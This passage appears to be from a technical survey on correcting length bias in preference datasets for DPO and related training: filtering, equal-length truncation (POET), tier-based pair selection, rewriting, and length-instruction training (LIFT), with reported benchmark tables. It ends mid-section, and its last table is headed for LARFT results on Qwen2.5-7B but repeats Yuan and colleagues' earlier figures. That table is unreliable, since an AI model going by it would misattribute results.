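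The results in the audit section suggest that the model learns to prefer longer answers from a minority of easy pairs. Symmetric binning equalizes the number of pairs in each direction, but not how much the model learns from them.

Suppose the longer answer wins 500 of 1,000 pairs. In 100 of those 500, the chosen answer is a full list of steps and the rejected one is a single vague line. The updates from these 100 pairs all point the same way and add up. The other 900 pairs are close calls with no common pattern, so their updates largely cancel. The model learns to prefer full lists of steps, which are long, even though longer and shorter answers win equally often.

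Two further experiments test this explanation. In one, Singhal and colleagues removed the middle of the RLCD data, where confidence was near zero, and trained on the rest. The overall pattern of confidence did not change, which suggests that a small number of pairs is enough to teach the model about length. In the other, they trained only on the less confident half of the pairs. The correlation with length fell to 0.31 on Stack, but only to 0.57 on RLCD and 0.67 on WebGPT, and accuracy fell on all three. The correlation should have disappeared if the easy pairs were the sole cause, so they seem to be sufficient to produce the bias but not necessary.

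The RLCD result may also reflect a preference for detail rather than for length itself. RLCD's chosen answers come from prompts that ask for a good answer, and good answers may contain more concrete detail. A reward model can learn to favor detail from pairs with symmetric length gaps, and it will then score longer answers higher because they tend to contain more detail.

Adding pairs did better than removing them in these experiments. Singhal and colleagues enlarged the dataset by 25% with pairs that marked a rejected answer as chosen over an answer written for a different prompt. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. The effect on PPO was less consistent. Average length fell from 230 tokens to 139 on WebGPT, hardly changed on Stack, and rose from 94 to 112 on RLCD. In DPO, the added pairs would raise the probability of answers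 that annotators had rejected, so the method would need to be tested separately there.

### Drawing fixed shares

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use balanced sampling while choosing data for DPO. Their datasets have separate labels for different aspects of quality. They train a small reward model on each aspect, look for pairs on which the aspects agree, and run DPO on those pairs only. If the small reward models preferred long answers, the selection would too, so the method adjusts the share of longer winners in their training data:

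$$\hat f^{+}=\frac{e^{f^{+}/\tau}}{e^{f^{+}/\tau}+e^{f^{-}/\tau}}$$

Here f<sup>+</sup> is the original share of pairs in which the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one, f<sup>−</sup> is the share in which it is shorter, and τ is a temperature that the developer sets. In the invented dataset, 65% of pairs have longer winners. A temperature of 1 reduces that share to 57%, and a temperature of 2 reduces it to 54%. A sample of 500 pairs at a temperature of 1 would have 287 longer winners and 213 shorter ones. The temperature has to stay above about 0.5, because lower values make the imbalance worse. At 0.2, the share rises to 82%.

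Fixing the shares of pairs with longer and shorter winners controls only the direction of the length gaps, not their size. If longer winners exceed the losers by 200 words on average and shorter winners fall short by 20, an even split still has a mean gap of +90 words. Symmetric binning prevents this, but it needs enough pairs at every gap size.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with DPO on the 30% of UltraFeedback that their method selected. The model's LC win rate was 26.1%, compared with 21.1% for DPO on all the pairs with the same kind of labels. Selection worked less well when they removed both the balanced sampling and the length penalty in the reward models' loss, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two corrections. The sampling also applied to the reward models' data and not to the DPO pairs, so the result is only indirect evidence for length-balanced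 DPO data.

### Choosing a different pair for the same prompt

When a prompt has several candidate answers, a developer can keep the prompt and choose a different two as the pair. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) does this for a model that builds its own training data. After one round of DPO, the model's implicit reward ranks its new answers, and the top and bottom answers become a pair for the next round. The ranking favours long answers, so each round would make the next round's answers longer. Subtracting a small length penalty before ranking made the mean length gap between the paired answers about 98% smaller and left the top answers slightly shorter on average.

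*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) replaces one or two of the rejected answers with others picked by length. In the original pairs, chosen answers were usually shorter than rejected ones for Phi-3 and longer for Llama3. The change increased the number of factual claims in the trained models' answers. But the paper describes the replacement in contradictory ways. For Phi-3, one passage describes shorter rejected answers, which would narrow the length gap, and another describes longer ones, which would widen it. This makes it hard to count the result as evidence for or against length balancing.

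### What filtering costs

Symmetric binning discards more pairs when the length imbalance is larger. It could keep at most 89% of the pairs in WebGPT, 81% in Stack and 74% in RLCD. It could keep at most 26% of the Gemma2 pairs that Curci and colleagues generated, where a wordy model supplied all the chosen answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes data with the opposite imbalance, where the chosen answers follow a short template and the rejected ones are long free-form text. The model already answered without giving reasons before DPO, in 28 words on average, and standard DPO on that data cut its answers to 15. If almost every pair has its length gap in the same direction, there are too few opposite pairs to match them with, and the developer has to change the answers themselves.

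Smaller datasets need wider bins, because balancing narrow ones can discard a large share of the pairs to correct an imbalance that is only chance. If ten pairs fall into a bin and its mirror image combined, and either answer is equally likely to be the longer one, the two counts will still differ by about 2.5 on average. Balancing them then discards about a quarter of the pairs. With 1,000 pairs in the two bins, the loss is about 2.5%.

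Losing pairs doesn't always do much harm. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept a random 30% of their UltraFeedback pairs, the LC win rate fell from 21.1% to 19.6%. With a random half of HelpSteer, a smaller dataset, it fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The effect also varies by task. In *Olmo 3*, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on AIME were still rising. A developer with several hundred thousand chat pairs can probably filter them strictly without losing much performance, but the same filter could hurt performance in mathematics.

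Overcorrecting toward shorter winners is worse than losing data. In the UltraFeedback-short experiment by Lu and colleagues, a model trained only on pairs in which the shorter answer won performed badly.

Length filters can also change which tasks the dataset covers. A ratio filter tends to remove prompts with short answers, where a few extra words can double the length. A cap on the length gap tends to remove prompts that call for essays or long explanations. Symmetric binning removes the most pairs from tasks where longer answers win most often, including those where people had good reason to want more detail.

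Djuhera and colleagues found that filters unrelated to length can greatly change the mix of tasks in a dataset. They combined five DPO datasets and kept pairs with well-written prompts and high reward scores. Requests for information made up 28.5% of the filtered mix, compared with 48.6% of TuluDPO, the largest source (or 38%, according to another passage in the paper). Reasoning prompts fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. A Llama model trained on the filtered mix scored 79.4 on IFEval, slightly below the 80.4 it reached with TuluDPO. The score rose to 81.1 after they added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs and 3,000 information and reasoning pairs. Balancing within each task category would limit such shifts, though it leaves fewer pairs in each bin.

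Balancing should come after any other selection, because selection can create a new imbalance, as TracIn did with Human-155k. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, two other methods for estimating a pair's usefulness also raised the share of pairs won by the shorter answer, from about 40% to 57.2% with influence functions and 45.3% with TRAK.

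## Building pairs of similar length

If filtering would leave too few pairs, a developer can make new ones by cutting answers, rewriting them, or sampling several and considering length when choosing two. The same techniques can produce pairs in which the shorter answer always wins, but that is a different goal from balancing length.

### Cutting both answers to the same length

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the simplest of these methods, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET):

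1. Count the tokens in both answers.
2. Cut the longer answer to the length of the shorter one.
3. Keep the original label and run DPO as usual.

POET cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, DPO trains on the first 100 tokens of each. Because the two answers are then equally long, their shared drift cancels out of the margin. POET keeps every pair and has no settings to tune.

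Truncated pairs may have the wrong label, because annotators compared whole answers and may have preferred the longer one for its second half. Xiao and colleagues argue that most of the difference in quality comes from the opening. They cut 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had two instruction-tuned models finish the fragments, and scored the results with the reward model ArmoRM. Even when the openings were short, completions of the chosen answers scored higher than completions of the rejected ones, and the gap grew more slowly as the openings got longer.

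The POET paper also proves that DPO on openings of equal length has the same optimal model as DPO on whole answers, provided the labels compare what each opening is likely to lead to. In practice, POET reuses the labels for whole answers, so how closely the proof applies depends on how often the two kinds of label agree.

To estimate this, Xiao and colleagues had a model finish each cut answer and checked whether ArmoRM still ranked it the same way against the intact shorter one. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4% of cases for UltraFeedback's own answers, and in 93.8% and 98.5% for two sets of answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote to the same prompts. The last figure is probably inflated, since ArmoRM had also labeled that set.

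Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, give separate evidence that openings matter most. They cut both answers in each pair to the same fraction of their original length, keeping the beginning, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Training on full answers raised the LC win rate from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on the first half of each answer gave 25.2%, and the first 40% gave the same 24.9% as full answers. The first quarter gave 21.1%, no improvement on the rate before training.

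However, when Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on answers from the same dataset cut to half their length, its overall accuracy stayed at 76%, but its accuracy on chat fell from 81% to 73% while its accuracy on reasoning rose. They warn that training on truncated data may improve the metrics while moving the model further from what people value.

### Results with POET

Xiao and colleagues tested POET with DPO and with SimPO, a related method that averages log-probabilities over tokens and has no reference model. Each table cell gives the result without POET, then with it.

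| Starting model | Method | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | DPO | 12.9 → 24.7 | 10.6 → 17.7 | 1,569 → 1,401 |
| Llama-3-Base | DPO | 16.9 → 28.4 | 14.4 → 21.4 | 1,644 → 1,403 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | DPO | 65.9 → 70.4 | 63.3 → 58.2 | 1,998 → 1,615 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | DPO | 78.4 → 79.7 | 76.1 → 72.2 | 2,026 → 1,756 |
| Mistral-Base | SimPO | 20.0 → 24.2 | 18.0 → 23.7 | 1,777 → 1,939 |
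| Llama-3-Base | SimPO | 28.0 → 33.8 | 25.3 → 32.3 | 1,777 → 1,964 |

The judge was DeepSeek-V3 instead of AlpacaEval's usual GPT-4 Turbo, so these win rates aren't comparable with those from other papers.

Adding POET to DPO shortened the answers of all four models, but the two base models' answers still grew longer during preference training. They averaged 931 and 976 characters beforehand, so POET removed only about a quarter of the growth for Mistral-Base and a third for Llama-3-Base. One possible reason is that an answer's opening can indicate its length. An answer that starts by announcing ten tips will be long, and DPO can learn to prefer such openings without training on the later tips.

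Llama-3-Instruct's LC win rate rose, but its score fell from 36.3% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard, a test of 500 technical questions with no length correction. Xiao and colleagues attribute lower raw win rates to the judge's bias toward long answers. That may be right, but some of the shorter answers may also have left out information needed to answer the questions. The other three DPO models kept or improved their Arena-Hard scores.

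POET did especially well on safety, where the first few words often show whether a model is refusing. After DPO on pairs that favour the safer answer, Mistral-Base responded safely to 45.2% of a set of harmful requests, and POET raised this to 82.1%. For Llama-3-Base, the figure rose from 78.3% to 87.3%.

### Equal length or just shorter text?

POET also shortens the training text, and this alone could explain the gains. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral-Base on answers cut to a fixed share of their original length, and compared this with training on answers cut first to equal length and then to the same share. The table gives the LC win rates with DPO.

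| Share of text kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each answer's original length | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| Share of the pair's equal length | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |

Cutting both answers in proportion helped a little, and cutting them to equal length helped far more at every share. This may be because the margin has two parts, shared drift and learned difference. Halving both answers halves the length gap but also halves the number of tokens that carry the learned difference, so length influences the margin about as much as before. Making the lengths equal removes that influence, however much text remains.

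It is less clear how much the focus on openings adds. Lu and colleagues' modified DPO loss scores an equal number of randomly drawn tokens from each answer. On the same model, it reached an LC win rate of 22.4% with answers of 1,319 characters, close to POET's result. Shao and colleagues' loss gives almost no weight to tokens after about the 200th, and it reached only 15.1% with answers of 1,925 characters. Concentrating on early tokens therefore isn't enough. Equal counts can't be the full explanation either, because Shao and colleagues' weighting should also remove most of the length gap between two long answers.

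POET can also lower the LC win rate. With SimPO on three datasets of answers from Llama-3-8B models, it changed the rate by −2.8, +2.0 and +2.9 points. The drop occurred on the dataset where cutting the answers preserved the smallest share of rankings (93.8%) and where the chosen and rejected answers were closest in quality. However, the share of rankings preserved is an imperfect predictor of POET's effect, since Mistral-Base improved on UltraFeedback with a share of only 91.4%. Xiao and colleagues also advise against POET when the part that determines which answer is better comes last, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem.

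### What the model learns about stopping

A model ends its answer by producing a special end token. POET always removes the end of the longer answer, so its effect on when the model stops depends on how the training code handles this token. Xiao and colleagues don't discuss how their code does this.

If the code adds the end token before cutting the longer answer, only the shorter answer keeps its end token. The update then makes stopping at that point more likely if the shorter answer wins and less likely if it loses. In a dataset where the longer answer wins 60% of the time, training therefore discourages stopping overall. Balancing the pairs before cutting, so that the longer answer wins about half the time, would roughly cancel this effect.

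If the code cuts the longer answer and then adds the end token, that answer ends mid-sentence, and whenever it is the preferred one, the model learns to stop there. A third option is to leave the end token out of both answers. The pairs then don't directly train the model on when to stop, though training on the rest of the text can still change when it does.

The reported answer lengths only partly fit the idea that training pushes the model away from stopping. Answers grew by 162 and 187 characters when Xiao and colleagues added POET to SimPO, which already averages over tokens and so has less to gain from equal lengths. With DPO, answers shrank, so any such push must have been weaker than the effect of removing the length gap. A developer can check for it directly by counting how many answers hit the generation limit or break off before and after training.

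### Choosing among sampled answers

Sampling several answers to each prompt lets the developer look for pairs of similar length without cutting any text. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) considers length only among answers with similar scores, rather than penalizing it in every score.

The method trains a model over several rounds on its own answers, which the model also judges. Its predecessor, Self-Rewarding, marked the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and the answers grew longer with each round because the judge favoured length. Meta-Rewarding samples seven answers per prompt and averages up to 11 judgments of each, on a scale to 5. It then defines a top and a bottom tier with a parameter ρ:

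$$\text{top: } S\ge(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min},\qquad \text{bottom: } S\le(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}$$

The chosen answer is the shortest in the top tier, and the rejected answer is the longest in the bottom tier. When ρ = 0, this is the same as the old rule.

In an invented example, seven answers have scores of 4.8, 4.7, 4.5, 4.1, 3.5, 3.1 and 2.8, and lengths of 420, 260, 300, 210, 380, 150 and 120 words, respectively.

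| ρ | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Length gap (words) | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 words, score 4.8 | 120 words, score 2.8 | +300 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 260 words, score 4.7 | 120 words, score 2.8 | +140 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 210 words, score 4.1 | 380 words, score 3.5 | −170 | 0.6 |

A small ρ halves the length gap here with almost no loss of quality. A larger ρ reverses the gap and leaves little difference in quality to learn from. When ρ is above 0.5, the tiers overlap, and the rejected answer can score higher than the chosen one.

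*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tests the effect of ρ by changing it in the fourth round only. These are the AlpacaEval 2 results for Self-Rewarding with the tier rule added, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Version | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 3 | 34.87% | 34.59% | 1,967 |
| Round 4, ρ = 0 | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| Round 4, ρ = 0.1 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
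| Round 4, ρ = 0.3 | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Round 4, filter at 2,500 characters | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

Increasing ρ steadily shortened the answers, while the LC win rate barely changed. A simple length filter did worse on both win rates than the tier rule at ρ = 0.1. For the full Meta-Rewarding method, which also trains the judge, a ρ of 0.4 was needed to reduce the average length from 2,212 characters at ρ = 0 to 2,003. The right value therefore depends on the judge and has to be found through trial runs.

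Another option is to correct the reward scores before choosing pairs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* trains a small model to predict how much of a reward model's score comes from length, without assuming the relation is linear. When the corrected reward model labelled pairs for DPO, the chosen and rejected answers were noticeably closer in length than with the other methods tested.

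### Rewriting answers

Rewriting gives a developer the most control, because a language model can lengthen or shorten an answer on request. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses rewriting to create pairs in which a wordy answer loses, which most datasets lack. Its method, counterfactual data augmentation, starts with pairs in which neither answer is wordy. GPT-4o makes the rejected answer more verbose, and the chosen answer stays the same. The answers in each new pair differ greatly in length, but adding these pairs to the data offsets the usual imbalance in favor of wordy answers.

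The paper applied the procedure to reward models, separately for length and four other traits, and measured how often each model disagreed with the majority of three human judges. For length, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, which is only three or four verdicts per model because each trait had 100 human-judged pairs. It fell more for jargon (17.1 points) and vagueness (22.8 points). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not favoured either trait more than people did and the new pairs pushed them too far the other way. A developer should therefore confirm that a bias exists before adding pairs against it. The paper did not test how the procedure affects a DPO model's answers.

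Rewriting can also leave traces that reveal the label. The paper's example of a lengthened answer, about the benefits of exercise, adds a recommended daily duration and mentions cortisol, so it contains new facts and more technical language as well as more words. The rewriting model also has its own style. If it rewrites only rejected answers, DPO can learn to avoid that style and ignore length.

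To test existing models, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reduces this problem by rewriting twice. GPT-4o lengthens an answer, then rewrites the long version back to a normal length. The paper compares these two rewritten versions, so both carry the same traces. The training pairs, as the paper describes them, had only one rewrite, always of the rejected answer. For DPO it would be safer to rewrite both answers, or to rewrite chosen and rejected answers equally often.

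*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses ties to address the same problem. Rewriting one attribute can accidentally change others, so the method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels the two answers in each pair as equally good. A reward model trained on these ties learns that the accidental differences don't matter in themselves. Standard DPO has no label for a tie, but a developer could include the pair twice, once with each answer as chosen, so that the combined loss is lowest when the margin is zero.

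### Making the shorter answer win

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer. Developers often want those chains shorter, and they can build pairs in which the shorter answer is always preferred. Like Lu and colleagues' UltraFeedback-short, such data trains the model to prefer short answers, whereas balanced data would remove length as a cue.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) presents several "long2short" methods for transferring a long-reasoning model's skills to one that reasons briefly. One is DPO with the shortest correct answer as the chosen response. Two secondary accounts differ on the rejected answers. The blogger morluto describes them as longer but still correct, while BestHub's *Inside Kimi 1.5* also includes wrong ones. The difference matters because pairs with a wrong rejected answer teach correctness as well as brevity.

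Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, used only correct answers in their pairs, so that correctness would not affect the comparison. They sampled 16 answers to each mathematics question and kept only the questions that the model got right all 16 times. For each of these, they used the shortest answer as the chosen one and the longest as the rejected one. This gave about 800 pairs, and they trained for 50 steps.

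They trained a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the same pairs with plain DPO and with their own loss, Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO), and compared the two.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 length (tokens) | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 4,223 | 91.8% | 1,677 |
| DPO | 92.0% | 2,823 | 92.8% | 1,059 |
| LCPO | 91.4% | 2,033 | 93.0% | 796 |

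Training on the pairs with ordinary DPO shortened the text by about a third with almost no drop in accuracy, and the new loss shortened it by about half. Accuracy fell more on harder problems. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, LCPO halved the length, but accuracy fell from 51.5% to 48.8%.

The model didn't collapse as it did with UltraFeedback-short, probably in part because of how Hong and colleagues built the pairs. Both answers came from the model itself and were correct, so preferring the shorter one rarely meant preferring a worse one. The training was also very brief. The benchmarks check only the final answer, so they wouldn't detect an explanation that had become too terse for a reader.

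A further test used LCPO to train the model on questions it had always got wrong, so every chosen answer was incorrect. MATH-500 accuracy was still 92.0%, and answers were 26% shorter, so the model seems to learn little besides length from the pairs. Answers also got shorter outside mathematics. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the model trained on the original pairs wrote 55% less, and its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 64.2%.

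## Training on prompts that state a length limit

Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), a method from Yuan and colleagues, puts a word limit in the prompt and uses it to help decide which answer wins. This is meant to let the person writing the prompt choose the answer's length, which is not possible with length-balanced data or with pairs in which the shorter answer always wins. Many prompts leave the length open. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. LIFT appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at the EMNLP conference in 2025.

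LIFT copies existing preference pairs, adds a length limit to each copy's prompt, and swaps the labels if the originally chosen answer breaks that limit. It needs no new answers or annotation.

### How LIFT builds its pairs

1. Count the words in both answers, leaving out punctuation.
2. Leave out pairs whose lengths differ by fewer than 10 words.
3. Make two copies of each remaining pair, and begin each copy's prompt with the sentence "Answer the following instruction using N words or less."
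4. In one copy, set N to the longer answer's length plus 10. Both answers meet this loose limit, so the original labels stay.
5. In the other copy, draw N at random from between the two lengths. Only the shorter answer meets this binding limit, so it becomes the chosen answer, whichever answer won originally.
6. Run DPO on the copies together with the original pairs.

Take a pair with a chosen answer of 200 words and a rejected answer of 120. It produces three training pairs:

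| Limit in the prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 words | 120 words | original |
| 210 words or less | 200 words | 120 words | kept |
| 150 words or less (drawn from 120 to 200) | 120 words | 200 words | flipped |

The same two answers appear in every row, so the model can't fit all three pairs by always preferring one of them and has to take the limit into account. If the 120-word answer had won originally, it would win all three rows.

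The range for the random draw includes both ends, so a draw of exactly 200 would flip the labels even though the 200-word answer complies. This would happen about once in 81 draws for this pair. A developer can prevent it by ending the range one word below the longer answer's length.

Flipping also rewards an answer that annotators liked less. This probably did little harm in the original experiments, because Yuan and colleagues used OpenAssistant answers that people had ranked first and second, so the flipped winner was usually decent. In a dataset that pairs the best of several answers with the worst, flipping could teach the model to write badly whenever a limit is tight. A developer could guard against this by flipping only pairs whose shorter answer meets a minimum quality score.

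### Counting the labels

Without its near-ties, the OpenAssistant sample has 2,977 pairs and therefore yields 5,954 copies.

| Original pair | Limit | Copies | Winner | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | loose | 1,894 | longer | kept |
| Chosen answer longer | binding | 1,894 | shorter | flipped |
| Chosen answer shorter | loose | 1,083 | shorter | kept |
| Chosen answer shorter | binding | 1,083 | shorter | kept |

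Under these rules, 1,894 pairs should be flipped. Both versions of the paper report 1,083, but that is the number of pairs whose chosen answer was already the shorter one, which an upper limit never flips. The 1,083 is probably an error in the text. The paper could instead have swapped the sizes of the two groups, which would make 1,083 correct, but then the longer answer would have won only 36% of the original pairs, which would be unusual for human rankings.

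The shorter answer wins 4,060 of the 5,954 copies, or 68%, because the prompts state only upper limits. An upper limit can disqualify the longer answer but never the shorter one, so it can only move wins from longer answers to shorter ones. If the longer answer wins a share p of the original pairs, it wins p/2 of the copies, which is 32% here and would be 25% if the original pairs had been balanced.

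A model could therefore get 68% of the copies right by preferring the shorter answer whenever the template appears, without using the number in it. It would get 82% right if it used the number to reject any answer over the limit and picked the longer answer when both comply. Adding the original pairs weakens the preference for shorter answers, which win 58% of the combined pairs, excluding near-ties.

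Lower limits favor the longer answer instead, because "at least 150 words" can disqualify only the shorter one. If every pair had a loose and a binding limit of each kind, the longer answer would win 1/4 + p/2 of the time, or 57% for the OpenAssistant data. Using only binding limits, one upper and one lower per pair, would bring this to exactly 50%. But the model would then never see a prompt with a length limit where quality decides the winner, so it's probably worth keeping some loose limits and accepting a small imbalance.

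### Two benchmarks with a hard limit

To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues added upper length limits to the prompts of two existing tests. AlpacaEval-LI uses 802 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, leaving out three that already state a length. MT-Bench-LI uses the opening question from each of MT-Bench's 80 conversations, which cover subjects from coding to roleplay. Each question appears with three different limits, which makes 240 prompts.

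The limits come from answers by three strong models of early 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. On AlpacaEval-LI, the limit is the length of the shortest of their three answers to the original prompt. That answer is also the baseline, so the baseline always meets the limit.

The violation rate is the share of answers that exceed the length limit. An answer even one word over the limit loses automatically. If an answer complies, a GPT-4 judge compares it with the baseline. Yuan and colleagues explain in the preprint that the judge receives the original prompt without the limit. The judge's bias towards longer answers may therefore still help a model that uses most of its allowance.

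The automatic loss means a model's win rate can't exceed the share of its answers that comply. A higher win rate may reflect better answers or just fewer automatic losses.

### DPO with and without length limits

Yuan and colleagues trained four Llama models, including two base models with no prior instruction training. The table compares DPO on the original pairs with LIFT-DPO, which adds the copies with length limits. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval-LI result for DPO, then LIFT-DPO. The column for compliant answers divides the win rate by the share of answers within the limit.

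| Model | Violation rate | Win rate | Win rate among compliant answers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Base | 65.8% → 7.1% | 4.6% → 13.6% | 13% → 15% | 216 → 151 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 15.1% → 2.7% | 10.4% → 14.2% | 12% → 15% | 135 → 140 |
| Llama3-8B-Base | 58.1% → 6.1% | 5.0% → 11.1% | 12% → 12% | 202 → 153 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 7.1% → 3.1% | 25.1% → 25.6% | 27% → 26% | 143 → 161 |

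LIFT-DPO reduced violations for every model, with by far the largest reductions for the base models. All four models also violated fewer length limits and won more often on MT-Bench-LI, where the violation rate fell from 60.8% to 10.0% for Llama2-70B-Base and from 21.3% to 10.8% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

The higher win rates come almost entirely from avoiding automatic losses for exceeding the limit. When the base models trained with plain DPO stayed within the limit, they won about as often as the same models trained with LIFT-DPO. This comparison is rough, because the prompts on which a DPO model complies may not be typical. But it suggests that LIFT trains models to stay within the limit without making their answers much better or worse.

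The average answer lengths help show whether the models learned to follow the stated limit or just to write less. Llama3-8B-Instruct's average rose from 143 words to 161 while its violations fell by more than half, and Llama2-70B-Chat's answers also became slightly longer. If these two models had learned only to write less when they saw the template, their answers would have become shorter, so they must have fitted their answers to the limits more closely. The base models' answers became much shorter, which is consistent with either explanation.

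LIFT-DPO also trains on almost three times as many pairs as plain DPO, although the answers are the same. Yuan and colleagues didn't test a version in which every added limit was loose enough to leave the pair's original label unchanged. That control would show how much of the improvement comes from the binding limits and how much from simply seeing length instructions.

### Tighter limits, other wordings and lower limits

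A model that has learned to use the stated limit should also comply with limits that are rare in its training data. Yuan and colleagues multiplied every AlpacaEval-LI limit by factors from 0.9 down to 0.1. At a factor of 0.1, nearly all the limits were below 50 words, while most of the limits in training were between 50 and 300. Llama2-70B-Base with plain DPO broke almost every limit at that factor, and R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to the loss, followed a similar trend. With LIFT-DPO, the model broke fewer than 10% of the limits at every factor.

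A low violation rate at very tight limits doesn't mean the answers are useful. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for help improving their handwriting. With a limit of 80 words, the LIFT-DPO version of Llama3-8B-Instruct gave several tips in 70 words. With a limit of 20, it wrote 12 words saying it would be happy to help, and gave no advice. That answer meets the limit, but a short tip would have fit too. The test with scaled limits measured only violations, so it would count both answers as equally successful.

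Yuan and colleagues also tested length limits on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with limits of 0.1 to 0.9 times the length of the reference solution. Llama3-8B-Instruct sometimes exceeded the limits before LIFT-DPO training and never did afterward. The researchers didn't report how many solutions were correct. At the tightest setting, a problem with a 60-word reference solution has a six-word limit, which leaves room for the final number but not for any working.

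IFEval contains length limits that people wrote in many different ways, so it tests whether models follow wordings other than the training template. Twenty-two of its prompts set a maximum number of words, and another 22 set a maximum number of sentences. For Llama3-8B-Base, violations of the word limits fell from 63.6% with DPO to 16.7% with LIFT-DPO, and violations of the sentence limits fell from 48.5% to 22.7%. The training data had only one template and no sentence limits, so the model seems to have learned something more general than the template. The evidence is weaker for Llama3-8B-Instruct, where violations fell from 31.8% to 25.8% for word limits and from 13.6% to 9.1% for sentence limits. With 22 prompts of each kind, these changes are about one prompt each.

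Yuan and colleagues also applied LIFT to lower limits, using the words "at least" in the template. These are the violation rates for Llama3-8B-Instruct:

| Training | AlpacaEval prompts with a lower limit | IFEval prompts with a lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 19.8% | 30.6% |
| LIFT-DPO | 3.2% | 19.4% |

The IFEval column covers only 36 prompts, but the AlpacaEval result is clear. It is also harder to explain as a general shift in length than the results for upper limits, because the LIFT-DPO model gave slightly shorter answers than the DPO model to prompts without a limit (289 words against 308), yet fell short of the lower limits far less often. It is unclear from the paper whether the same model had also learned upper limits. Yuan and colleagues did not test ranges such as "100 to 300 words", which combine both kinds of limit.

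### Supervised fine-tuning against DPO

A simpler approach would be supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good answers without using rejected ones. It would need only prompts with a stated length and answers that comply. Yuan and colleagues used this as the stage before DPO, training on the chosen answers to prompts with length instructions. Their preprint reports that Llama2-70B-Base broke 62.6% of the AlpacaEval-LI length limits before any of this training, 46.7% after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 7.1% after LIFT-DPO.

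Llama2-70B-Chat broke 28.2% of the length limits before supervised fine-tuning and 50.5% after it. Training on the OpenAssistant answers may have replaced the chat model's tendency to write shorter answers, so part of the apparent weakness of supervised fine-tuning may come from these particular answers.

Schenke and Baumann (2025) had much better results with supervised fine-tuning in *Controlled Diversity*. They took questions and ChatGPT answers from UltraChat, a large set of synthetic conversations, and added the exact length of each answer to its question. They expressed length in characters, letters, seconds of speech or centimetres of printed text. Before training, answers by Llama 3.1 8B missed the requested length by 108% on average. One pass through 128,000 examples cut this to 7.61%, and three passes to 6.05%.

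Further training with DPO reduced the average error to 4.64%, but the DPO model did worse than the supervised one on characters and speech. ORPO, a method that combines imitation of the chosen answer with a penalty on the rejected one, reached 3.12% and improved on every kind of length. PPO increased the error to 7.16%.

The models failed outside the lengths they had trained on. When Schenke and Baumann asked the ORPO model for exactly 10 characters about the speed of a swallow, it wrote 74, and when they asked for 50, it wrote 106. For 100 to 300 characters, its answers to the same question were within about 10% of the target. The models' training also did not transfer to word counts, which it had not covered. LIFT-DPO did better on both kinds of transfer. It complied with limits well below its usual training range, and its training on word limits partly carried over to sentence limits.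 But staying below a limit is much easier than hitting an exact length, because an answer can be far shorter than the limit and still comply.

*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) also trained models on stated lengths, and in its experiments supervised fine-tuning made them worse. It scored the models on the benchmark from *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), where 100 means that every answer has exactly the requested length. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of four models.

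| Study | Requested length | Training examples | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After a method that compares answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | at most N words | copies of 2,977 pairs | 62.6% violations | 46.7% violations | 7.1% violations (DPO) |
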